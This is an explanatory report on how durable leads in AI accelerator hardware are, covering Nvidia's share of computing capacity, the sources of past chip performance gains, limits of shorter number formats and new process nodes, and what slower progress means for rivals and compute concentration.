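# How durable are leads in AI accelerator hardware, and what that means for compute concentration

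## What is a lead in AI accelerators, and who holds it now?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs in bulk, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Developers use thousands of accelerators at once to train a model, and then more to run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. The most widespread accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which descend from chips for video games. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon designs Trainium chips. The other large designers are AMD, also American, and Huawei, in China. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing power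 the AI industry has and who supplies it.

How long such a lead lasts matters because governments have begun to base policy on it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but this limits China's access only while Chinese companies cannot make comparable chips or buy them elsewhere. Proposals to oversee AI development through its hardware suppliers similarly depend on there being few suppliers. A ten-year lead leaves time to write and enforce rules, while a two-year lead may be gone before the rules take effect.

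### From design to data centre

Nvidia is a fabless designer, meaning that it designs its chips and pays another company to make them. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. Some companies divide this work. Google, for example, designs the general architecture of its TPUs and pays the chip company Broadcom to turn it into a physical layout and place the manufacturing orders.

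The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Each generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node and named in nanometres, packs transistors (the switches that do the computing) more densely than the one before. The most advanced nodes need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which draw features smaller than a virus, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

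A processor can work on numbers only as fast as memory delivers them. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of HBM for Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024, with a transfer rate of 3.35 terabytes per second. The later B200 has 180 gigabytes and moves 8 terabytes per second. HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator, and most of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. In late 2025, the supply of HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on how many accelerators the industry could produce.

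TSMC then joins the processor dies and the HBM into one unit, a step known as advanced packaging. Adding a circuit board and power delivery completes the accelerator. When Epoch AI counts component costs, it stops at the accelerator and excludes the ordinary processors, network switches and cooling around it, which belong to the server or the building. This boundary has become less natural over time, because Nvidia's customers now buy most of its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in racks that link 72 GPUs and cost roughly $3 million each.

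The last part of a lead is software. Nvidia's CUDA platform gives programmers many ready-made functions for its GPUs. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) explains that a firm that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia and finds it a nuisance to move, even to cheaper or faster hardware. Economists would call this a switching cost, and the usual name for it in chips is software lock-in.

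Several companies in this chain hold leads, some of them larger than Nvidia's. ASML, for example, has no competitor for its machines. But a lead in accelerators usually means a lead among chip designers, most of which use the same foundry, TSMC. Any advantage TSMC has over other manufacturers is available to AMD and Google as well as Nvidia, provided they can get enough of its output. Huawei is the exception because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain.

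### Three measures of a lead

A lead can be measured by lag, performance ratio or market share. Lag is the number of years between the leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. The performance ratio is the leader's performance divided by the follower's on the same date. It can be calculated per chip or per dollar, and the two results often differ because a weaker chip may be cheap enough to be the better buy. The faster chips improve, the larger the performance ratio for a given lag. Market share depends on much besides the chip.

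The most widely used unit for comparing the performance of AI accelerators is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the same figure for an H100. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored as eight binary digits. Shorter formats are faster but less precise, and 8 bits is now common both in training at the major AI companies and in inference. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

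Two chips from 2025 show how much the size of a lead depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates quarterly sales and prices for each model. In those estimates, Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X are each worth about 2.5 H100-equivalents and are both rated at 1,400 watts, so neither leads in performance per chip. A B300 cost about $43,000 and an MI355X about $27,500, so AMD offered over one and a half times as much peak computation per dollar. Nvidia led by about nine months in time, because its B200, which has the same peak performance as the B300, first shipped in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the MI355X in the third quarter of 2025. In that later quarter, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s and AMD about 12,400 MI355Xs. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the MI355X had only just come out, but across all models Nvidia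 still outsold AMD by about nine to one.

Claims of parity on a specification sheet are common, but they are weak evidence of market share. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Google's new TPU 8i was comparable to or better than Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom sells the TPU, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. Even if he is right, the claim concerns only the performance ratio.

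The H100-equivalent is based on chips' specification sheets, and Epoch AI describes it as an imperfect proxy. Its main omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, although it has 141 gigabytes of HBM to the H100's 80 and moves data over 40% faster, which can matter a great deal for inference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that also includes memory and the links between chips, and estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A designer whose chips have a lot of memory may therefore hold a larger share of useful capacity than of H100-equivalents. The choice of 8 bits matters less, because halving the length of the format roughly doubles peak speed on most chips, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same in any format.

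### Shares of capacity and shares of revenue

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, because its chips are more powerful than average. The table compares these shares of capacity with shares of spending. Its first column adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with fourth-quarter 2025 figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The other two columns use Epoch AI's volumes and prices for the third quarter.

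| Designer | Capacity sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | Capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025 | Spending in the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 67% | 64% | 79% |
| Google | 18% | 21% | 7% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Amazon | 5% | 6% | 3% |
| Huawei | 3% | 4% | 7% |

These are rough numbers. Chip companies rarely disclose their sales, and Epoch AI works backwards from revenue and reported prices. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two from bottom to top. Amazon shows how large an error can be: Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and then Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which the table uses. The counts also refer to chips sold, which run ahead of chips at work. Epoch AI put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents and guessed that 16 million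 of them were in operation. (That 20 million chips came to 20 million H100-equivalents is a coincidence. Older and smaller chips happened to balance the newer ones.)

News reports usually give Nvidia a much larger share. *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*, an August 2026 Bloomberg News article on Advisor Perspectives, put it at roughly 90% of the accelerator market, and Koh, in November, cited industry estimates of around 80%. These figures need not contradict Epoch AI's, because counting money instead of computation and leaving out some chips gives roughly the same results.

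Nvidia accounted for 64% of the capacity sold in the third quarter of 2025 but 79% of the spending, because it charges more for the same capacity. For each H100-equivalent, the buyer of a B300 pays about $17,000, while Google pays about $5,000 for its TPU v7. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after the cost of production, is about 75%. Google pays Broadcom around $12,000 for a TPU v7, which has nearly the same peak speed as a B200. Amazon's Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has two-thirds of the peak speed of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000.

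The rest comes from what the analyst counts. AMD and Nvidia sell merchant chips, which any customer may buy. Google and Amazon design custom chips mainly for their own data centres, and a survey of the merchant market omits them. Excluding those two companies raises Nvidia's share of the spending in that quarter to 87%, and excluding Huawei as well raises it to 95%.

Revenue share is more useful to an investor because it tracks profit. Capacity share is better for questions about who can train and run AI models, because a TPU in a Google data centre computes just as well whether or not Google paid a market price for it. The boundary between merchant and custom chips is also becoming less clear. Google has begun to let customers use TPUs outside its own data centres, and as such sales grow, surveys of the merchant market may start to include chips they previously left out. Nvidia's reported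 share could then fall without any change in the hardware. Shares by designer also differ from shares by owner. Five large cloud and internet companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count, and Nvidia's chips are a large part of what most of them hold.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. The computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023 the rate was closer to sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's suppliers have at least kept up. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments.

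A doubling in three months probably doesn't mark the start of a change in the lead. The industry sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and 22% of them were Google's. If total sales then grew on trend, Google's share of new capacity fell to about a sixth in the spring of 2026 and rose to about a quarter in the summer. This crude extrapolation suggests that the share rises and falls as one generation of TPU replaces another, so a single quarter is a poor guide to whether Nvidia is losing ground. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published in November, put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. That would be a modest decline from two-thirds at the end of 2025, small enough to come from differences in how people count.

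## Where have the gains in AI chips come from, and how much can smaller transistors and shorter numbers still add?

The speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled roughly every year and a half since 2007. Smaller transistors account for only a small part of that gain. Most of the rest came from changes that engineers can make only once or a few times, such as using fewer bits for each number, so the past rate is an uncertain guide to the next ten years.

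### How fast the chips have improved

The most detailed measurements of Nvidia's progress come from an MIT FutureTech paper, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers the specifications of 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. It fits an exponential curve to each measure, Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by β.

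Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (FP16) doubled every 1.43 years, and on 32-bit numbers (FP32) every 1.67 years, but memory size and bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, each took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Launch prices doubled every five years and power ratings every fifteen. The best GPU of each year improved a little faster than the average, with an FP16 doubling time of 1.32 years, but its price also rose faster, by 23% a year.

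Both speed trends already include a move to shorter numbers. From 2020, Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP32 figures switch to TensorFloat-32, which has only 19 bits despite its name (Lemieux and Overton, *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, 2026). Their FP16 trend uses FP32 speeds for older chips, because Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016. It also includes the arrival in 2017 of tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in a single operation. Together, FP16 hardware and tensor cores raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Without that increase, the doubling time for the best GPUs would be about 1.75 years instead of 1.32. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) kept tensor cores separate, covered a wider range of chips, and found an FP32 doubling time of 2.3 years.

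Nvidia advertises a much faster rate. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that AI performance rose a thousandfold in the eight years to 2024, or 138% a year. The law compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second if it can skip half of them because they involve zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes formats and rests on only five GPUs. Developers did adopt shorter formats, so the objection matters more for future gains than for past ones. Continuing at the same pace would take formats from 4 bits to 1 bit, the shortest possible, by 2032.

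US export rules use a measure that removes part of the gain from shorter numbers. Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that halves the bits and doubles the speed has the same TPP as before. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which pairs the B300 GPU with an Nvidia central processor, has about 200 times the TPP of the P100. Because the P100's fastest format has 16 bits and the GB300's has 4, raw operations per second rose four times as much, or about 800-fold. Over nine years, a 200-fold gain is 80% a year and an 800-fold gain is 110%. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, so TPP per dollar rose only 37-fold, or 49% a year.

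### The thousandfold gain of 2012 to 2023

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of these gains at a chip conference in August 2023. His slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), start with the K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations per second, and end with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He divided the gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, gives the same figures. The last column of the table converts each factor into doublings to make their contributions easier to compare.

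| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Process, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |

Making numbers four times shorter gave a sixteenfold gain because the circuitry for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of significant digits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules of energy and 7,700 square micrometres of silicon, while an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and 282 square micrometres.

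Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. A processor has to fetch and decode every instruction and collect the numbers it applies to, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example, however much arithmetic the instruction does. For a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, this overhead is about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction does many multiplications and additions at once, so the overhead falls to between 16% and 22% of the arithmetic energy. Little more can be gained this way, because eliminating an overhead of 16% would save only about a seventh of the energy.

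Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since 2020 can do this when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles their peak speed. Developers have to force a model into that pattern to benefit. For those who don't, the gain over the period was 500-fold.

Dally's process factor of 2.5 looks surprisingly small. It covers three process steps, and TSMC says that one step alone, from 16 to 7 nanometres, tripled the density of logic, the transistors that do the computing. His figure probably reflects faster and more efficient transistors, while the benefit of having more of them appears under the other headings. For example, chips made with an older process would not have had room for tensor cores. Nvidia also has some interest in crediting its own designers over its foundry. But even if the true process factor were twice as large, it would explain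 less than a quarter of the ten doublings.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by dividing the total TPP of all AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, TPP per dollar rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing the P100 with the GB300 gives the same rate over a period three times as long, so the rate probably isn't specific to those twelve quarters.

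Progress was uneven, though. Until the middle of 2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year because most of the money still went on H100s and H200s. It then grew by roughly 100% a year as Blackwell chips took over. Because the series covers only one change of generation, it is weak evidence about the next one, and its growth rate would be quite different if it had ended 18 months earlier.

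Epoch AI's price data are another weakness. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU. The series also uses one fixed price for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it misses any discounts on the others.

How much the latest chips improve on older ones depends heavily on the number format. In Epoch AI's data, a GB300 offers 2.3 times the TPP per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. But the B300 inside it performs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual twice. At 8 bits, the GB300's gain per dollar is only about 1.5-fold, less than the older GB200's gain of nearly 1.8-fold. SemiAnalysis likewise reports that the B300's 4-bit speed is over 50% higher than the B200's, while the two chips have the same 8-bit speed. A developer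 who cannot use 4-bit numbers has therefore gained a good deal less from Blackwell than the average suggests.

### How few bits are enough?

Four bits can form only 16 patterns. In FP4, the 4-bit format on Blackwell chips, two of them stand for zero and the others for plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes this small set of values workable by dividing numbers into blocks of 16 and storing an 8-bit scale factor for each block. The chip multiplies by the scale factor afterwards, so each block can cover a different range. The scale factors add half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026). A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would need 2.5 bits per number, so it would use 44% less memory than NVFP4, not half as much.

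The savings from shorter numbers are shrinking too. Lemieux and Overton point out that short formats have reduced the resources needed for multiplication so much that addition now uses more. Addition needs longer numbers because it accumulates many small products, so shortening the inputs further does little to reduce the resources it uses.

Short number formats are harder to use in training than in inference, because small rounding errors can build up over a long run. Nvidia reported the first large trial in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge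 and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests the 4-bit model scored almost three points lower, which Nvidia thought might be noise.

These results required several precautions. Nvidia kept about 16% of the model's main layers in BF16, a 16-bit format; training broke down when all of these layers used 4 bits. It also applied a transform that spreads extreme values over their neighbours, and rounded some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would cancel on average.

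Better training methods have not removed the need for longer numbers. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several research groups and tested them on runs of up to a trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model failed after about 300 billion tokens when all layers were in 4 bits. It succeeded when the last 15% of the layers were in BF16, with a final loss just under 1.2% worse than in a run entirely in BF16. The gap was about 0.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so results from short trials of even more extreme formats may not hold in longer runs.

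*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports more encouraging results from the largest run so far, in which Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At three points, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to BF16 and continued training it for comparison. The 4-bit loss was on average less than 0.4% higher. This model also kept the last 15% of its network and several other sensitive parts in longer formats, so the run shows that FP4 training works when some of the model doesn't use it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the hardware, but it has published the model and the training recipe.

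That exception limits what shorter formats can add. A GB200 performs 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest moves to 4 bits, the whole calculation takes 0.85/4 + 0.15, or 36%, of the original time, making it 2.8 times as fast. A 2-bit format twice as fast as the 4-bit one would raise this only to 3.9 times, a gain of about 40%. This rough calculation leaves out memory and communication, which would usually reduce the benefit further.

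Benchmark results fall short of peak speeds in the same way. The peak speed of a GB200 using 4-bit numbers is five times that of an H100 using 8-bit numbers. When Nvidia trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on equal numbers of each GPU, the GB200 system was up to 3.2 times as fast, even with improvements in software and in the links between chips.

Researchers disagree about whether anything below 4 bits is worthwhile. *QuEST* (2025) tested training with very short numbers and fitted formulas to the results, which put the best precision at about 4 bits for models trained on plenty of data. *ParetoQ* (2025) found that compressed models of a given size often did better at 2 and 3 bits than at 4, although 1 bit clearly hurt accuracy. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) similarly recommends choosing the lowest precision that remains stable and using the saved memory for more parameters. These findings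 are compatible if very short formats mainly help with storage. A model with 2-bit parameters uses less memory and loads faster even if the chip expands the numbers before computing with them.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution about shorter numbers. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified form of training and concludes that low precision need not limit accuracy, but that errors then fall more slowly as computation increases. A format that uses fewer resources per step may therefore need more steps, which would matter most for the largest models.

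Even going all the way from 4 bits to 1 could add at most two doublings if speed rose in proportion, which is less than three years of progress at the rate FP16 speed has grown. Companies that have not yet reached 4 bits have more to gain. Huawei's Ascend chips still had no built-in support for the 4-bit format in April 2026, so its engineers had to simulate it.

### What new process nodes add

TSMC publishes the improvement it expects from each new process. The figures in the table come from TSMC's pages, except for the chip density of N3E, which comes from AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance*. A chip designer can get the full speed improvement or the full power saving, but not both.

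| Process compared with an earlier one | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Logic density | Whole-chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (7 nm) and N16 (16 nm) | up to 30% higher | 55% lower | 3× | – |
| N3E (3 nm) and N5 (5 nm) | about 20% higher | over 30% lower | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N2P (2 nm) and N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| A16 and N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | – | up to 1.10× |
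| A14 and N2 (2 nm) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | over 1.2× | about 1.2× |

N2, the first version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, entered production in 2025 and offers a 10% to 15% speed gain and 15% more density than N3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*. A16, which TSMC designed with AI chips in mind, delivers power through the back of the wafer, leaving more room for signals on the front. At the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC engineers presented a density gain of up to 10% for A16, measured on an ordinary processor core. Products that use A16 should appear in 2027 or 2028, Wccftech reports. TSMC plans to start producing A14 in 2028, and its successor, A13, saves only another 6% of area.

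Gains in density have slowed far more than gains in energy efficiency. Blackwell's dies use an enhanced version of the 5-nanometre process (N5), so Nvidia still has several steps to take. Multiplying the table's figures shows that moving from N5 to A16 would fit about 1.6 times as many transistors in the same area and cut power at the same speed to a little over a third. That density multiple is roughly half what the single step from N16 to N7 achieved for logic. The power saving would be a substantial gain for data centres that cannot get enough electricity.

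AI chips may not get the full efficiency gain that TSMC reports for its transistors. The 55% energy saving it gives for N7 would more than double efficiency by itself, yet Dally attributed only a 2.5-fold gain to all the process changes from 28 to 5 nanometres. An accelerator also uses energy to move data through wires and memory, which improve more slowly than transistors. A doubling of efficiency from process technology by the end of the decade seems plausible, but much more than that does not.

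One of the main obstacles is SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. TSMC's figure for whole-chip density assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. If N3E logic is 1.6 times as dense as N5 logic, but the whole chip is only 1.3 times as dense, the SRAM and analogue parts together shrank by just under a tenth. Comparing N2P with N3E gives about the same result. These estimates use rounded numbers, but they suggest that SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking.

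This hurts AI chips in particular because on-die memory saves so much energy. In figures that Lemieux and Overton cite for a 7-nanometre process, reading 64 bits takes 7.5 picojoules from a small SRAM and 350 from HBM. A designer who wants more SRAM now has to leave less space for arithmetic or make a larger chip.

Smaller transistors also used to be cheaper. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* notes that the newest processes typically no longer bring the usual savings. Public figures for the cost per transistor are scarce, but the density gain from N2P to A16 is small enough that each transistor becomes more expensive if an A16 wafer costs over 10% more than an N2P wafer.

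### Larger packages, memory and racks

Nvidia can still add transistors by using more silicon. *NVIDIA at GTC October* records a keynote in which Nvidia's management said that transistor counts keep rising although gains in speed and power efficiency have slowed. A single die can't grow much further because lithography machines print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's largest dies are already close to that limit. Blackwell GPUs therefore join two dies in one package. A B200 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but twice as many dies, so the speed of each die rose by only about a quarter.

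Larger packages can keep performance per chip growing for years, and future ones may hold more than two dies. They improve performance per dollar less, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon and the electricity to run it. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 speed per dollar has grown by 41% a year, compared with 62% for speed alone.

Memory bandwidth limits much of inference more than arithmetic speed does. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Since Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, bandwidth has grown by 27% a year on the GPUs that use it. But across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth per dollar has grown by only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Shorter number formats reduce the amount of data to move, which may be a more lasting benefit than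 faster arithmetic.

Connecting more chips also helps because a large model can then use the memory of many GPUs. H100 servers link eight GPUs at full speed, and Blackwell racks link 72. Nvidia (2025) claimed that a 100-megawatt data centre with these racks would get 40 times as much output from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as one with H100s. This is a best case under conditions Nvidia chose, and it includes the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and nearly twice as many dies. Still, the gap between this 40-fold gain and the 3.2-fold gain in training suggests that linking more chips can matter more for inference than the speed of each chip.

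Product names are an unreliable guide to such gains. SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia called its next rack, Vera Rubin, "NVL144" because it had begun counting GPU dies instead of packages. The rack still holds 72 packages.

Specialisation can bring further gains, though some are available only once. Nvidia has cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI does not, and can use the space for tensor cores. By the B300, there was little left to remove. Dally lists sparser models, more efficient ways to represent numbers, and memory stacked on top of the processor as future directions. His team also built a tiny experimental chip that performs up to 96 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. It reaches that figure only at its lowest voltage, where it runs slowly, and with half of its inputs set to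 zero. The result is stronger evidence that efficient circuits are possible than that a full-sized accelerator could match them.

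## Does slower progress shorten a lead or lengthen it?

Slower progress reduces the performance difference that a given delay produces, but it doesn't shorten the delay. It may even lengthen the delay, because rivals get a smaller return on what they spend on each new generation and buyers keep their old chips for longer.

### Lag and performance ratio

Suppose two companies improve their chips at the same steady rate, and one is L years behind the other. If performance doubles every D years, the leader's performance divided by the follower's is R = 2^(L/D). At D = 1.43 years, the recent doubling time for the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs, a two-year lag gives a ratio of 2.6. If doubling took four years, the same lag would give a ratio of 1.4.

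| Doubling time | Ratio at a one-year lag | At two years | At four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 years (16-bit speed) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.7 years (TPP per dollar) | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 3.4 years (memory bandwidth) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 years (hypothetical) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The formula can also be solved for the lag, as L = D × log₂R. A follower whose chips are 2.6 times slower is two years behind when performance doubles every 1.43 years, but 5.6 years behind when it doubles every four years. So the effect of a slowdown depends on whether the lag or the ratio stays the same.

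The lag stays the same if the follower repeats each of the leader's steps after a fixed delay, perhaps because it needs two years to study a new chip, design its own and start producing it. The ratio stays the same if something holds the follower back by a fixed factor, such as a ban on using the best manufacturing process. AMD, which uses the same foundry as Nvidia, is probably closer to the first case, and Huawei to the second.

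Even with a constant lag, a slowdown can look like rapid catching up. Suppose the leader's doubling time suddenly rises from 1.43 years to four, and the follower copies everything two years later. For those two years, the follower is still reproducing gains the leader made before the slowdown, so the ratio between leader and follower falls from 2.6 to 1.4 and stays there. Extrapolating from those two years would wrongly predict parity soon afterwards, because the follower remains two years behind.

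To close the gap completely, the follower has to improve faster than the leader. This takes T = ln(R)/(g_F − g_L), where R is the ratio of the leader's performance to the follower's, and g_F and g_L are the continuous growth rates of the follower and the leader, each equal to ln 2 divided by the doubling time. If the follower's rate is 20% higher than the leader's, a two-year lag takes ten years to close whether the leader's doubling time is 1.43 years or four years, because with slower doubling the gap is smaller but closes more slowly. For a lag of L years, T = L/(g_F/g_L − 1), so slower progress brings parity closer only if the leader's growth rate falls by a larger proportion than the follower's.

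### What brings followers closer

The leader slows down more than its followers when it reaches a limit first. For example, a follower still using 8-bit numbers can gain speed by moving to 4 bits, which Nvidia has already done.

Slower progress also gives know-how more time to spread before it becomes obsolete. Some of it is public from the start. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support Nvidia's own 4-bit format as well as the 4-bit and 6-bit formats of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware standards. A rival can adopt the public formats without inventing anything.

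Shared suppliers narrow the gap further. As designers run out of one-off improvements, more of the gains will come from TSMC and the memory makers, which also sell to the leader's rivals. The leader can still delay its rivals by reserving most of the early output.

Finally, a smaller performance ratio makes it easier for a follower to compete on price. If the leader's chip is 2.6 times as fast, the follower needs a 62% discount to match its performance per dollar. If it is 1.4 times as fast, the follower needs only 29%. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best GPUs from AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap with Nvidia's, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market.

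### Rising costs

Catching up also becomes more expensive. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Khan and Mann (2020) modelled what foundries charge for each process node. The TechSpot article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces their estimates for 2020.

| Process | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
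|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer at 16 nanometres and 71 at 5. The model therefore seems to compare chips with the same number of transistors, which take up less area on newer processes. Down to 7 nanometres, the smaller area more than offset the higher wafer price. At 5 nanometres it no longer did, although the process was new in 2020 and its price may have fallen since. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, adds that a meaningful share of very large AI chips is lost to defects, and that stacking memory creates further losses.

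Building a chip factory takes years and can cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026), and manufacturers are reluctant to expand because they would bear the losses if demand collapsed. These costs protect TSMC against other foundries more than they protect Nvidia against AMD, which can use the same factories.

Design costs are different because each designer has to recover them from its own sales. Nvidia outsold AMD by about nine to one in the third quarter of 2025, so an equally expensive design would cost AMD about nine times as much per chip sold. If a new generation improves performance by only 20%, AMD may not sell enough extra chips to justify the investment. A company with low sales could reasonably skip a generation or leave the market. Slow progress partly offsets this disadvantage, because a design stays competitive for longer and the company has more years to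 recover its cost.

Long supply contracts could also strengthen the leader. A buyer takes less risk in reserving several years' worth of chips if the chips won't soon be obsolete, and a follower cannot compete for orders that customers have already committed to the leader. It is uncertain whether slower progress would lead to longer contracts, since shortages also encourage them.

### How long old chips are worth running

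Khan and Mann argue that frontier developers cannot save money by using older AI chips. The larger transistors in these chips use so much energy that overall costs and slowdowns are at least ten times those of the best chips. Khan's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), gives a similar figure for a chip's three-year working life. But it defines "state-of-the-art" as anything made at 16 nanometres or below, which at the time included technology up to five years old. The tenfold figure therefore applies to much older chips, not to the previous generation.

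A more recent estimate for newer chips is much lower. The think tank IFP calculates that Chinese laboratories using Nvidia's H200, which predates Blackwell, could build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50% more. The H200 and Blackwell both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so Blackwell's energy advantage over the H200 is much smaller than that of the newer chips Khan and Mann considered over older ones.

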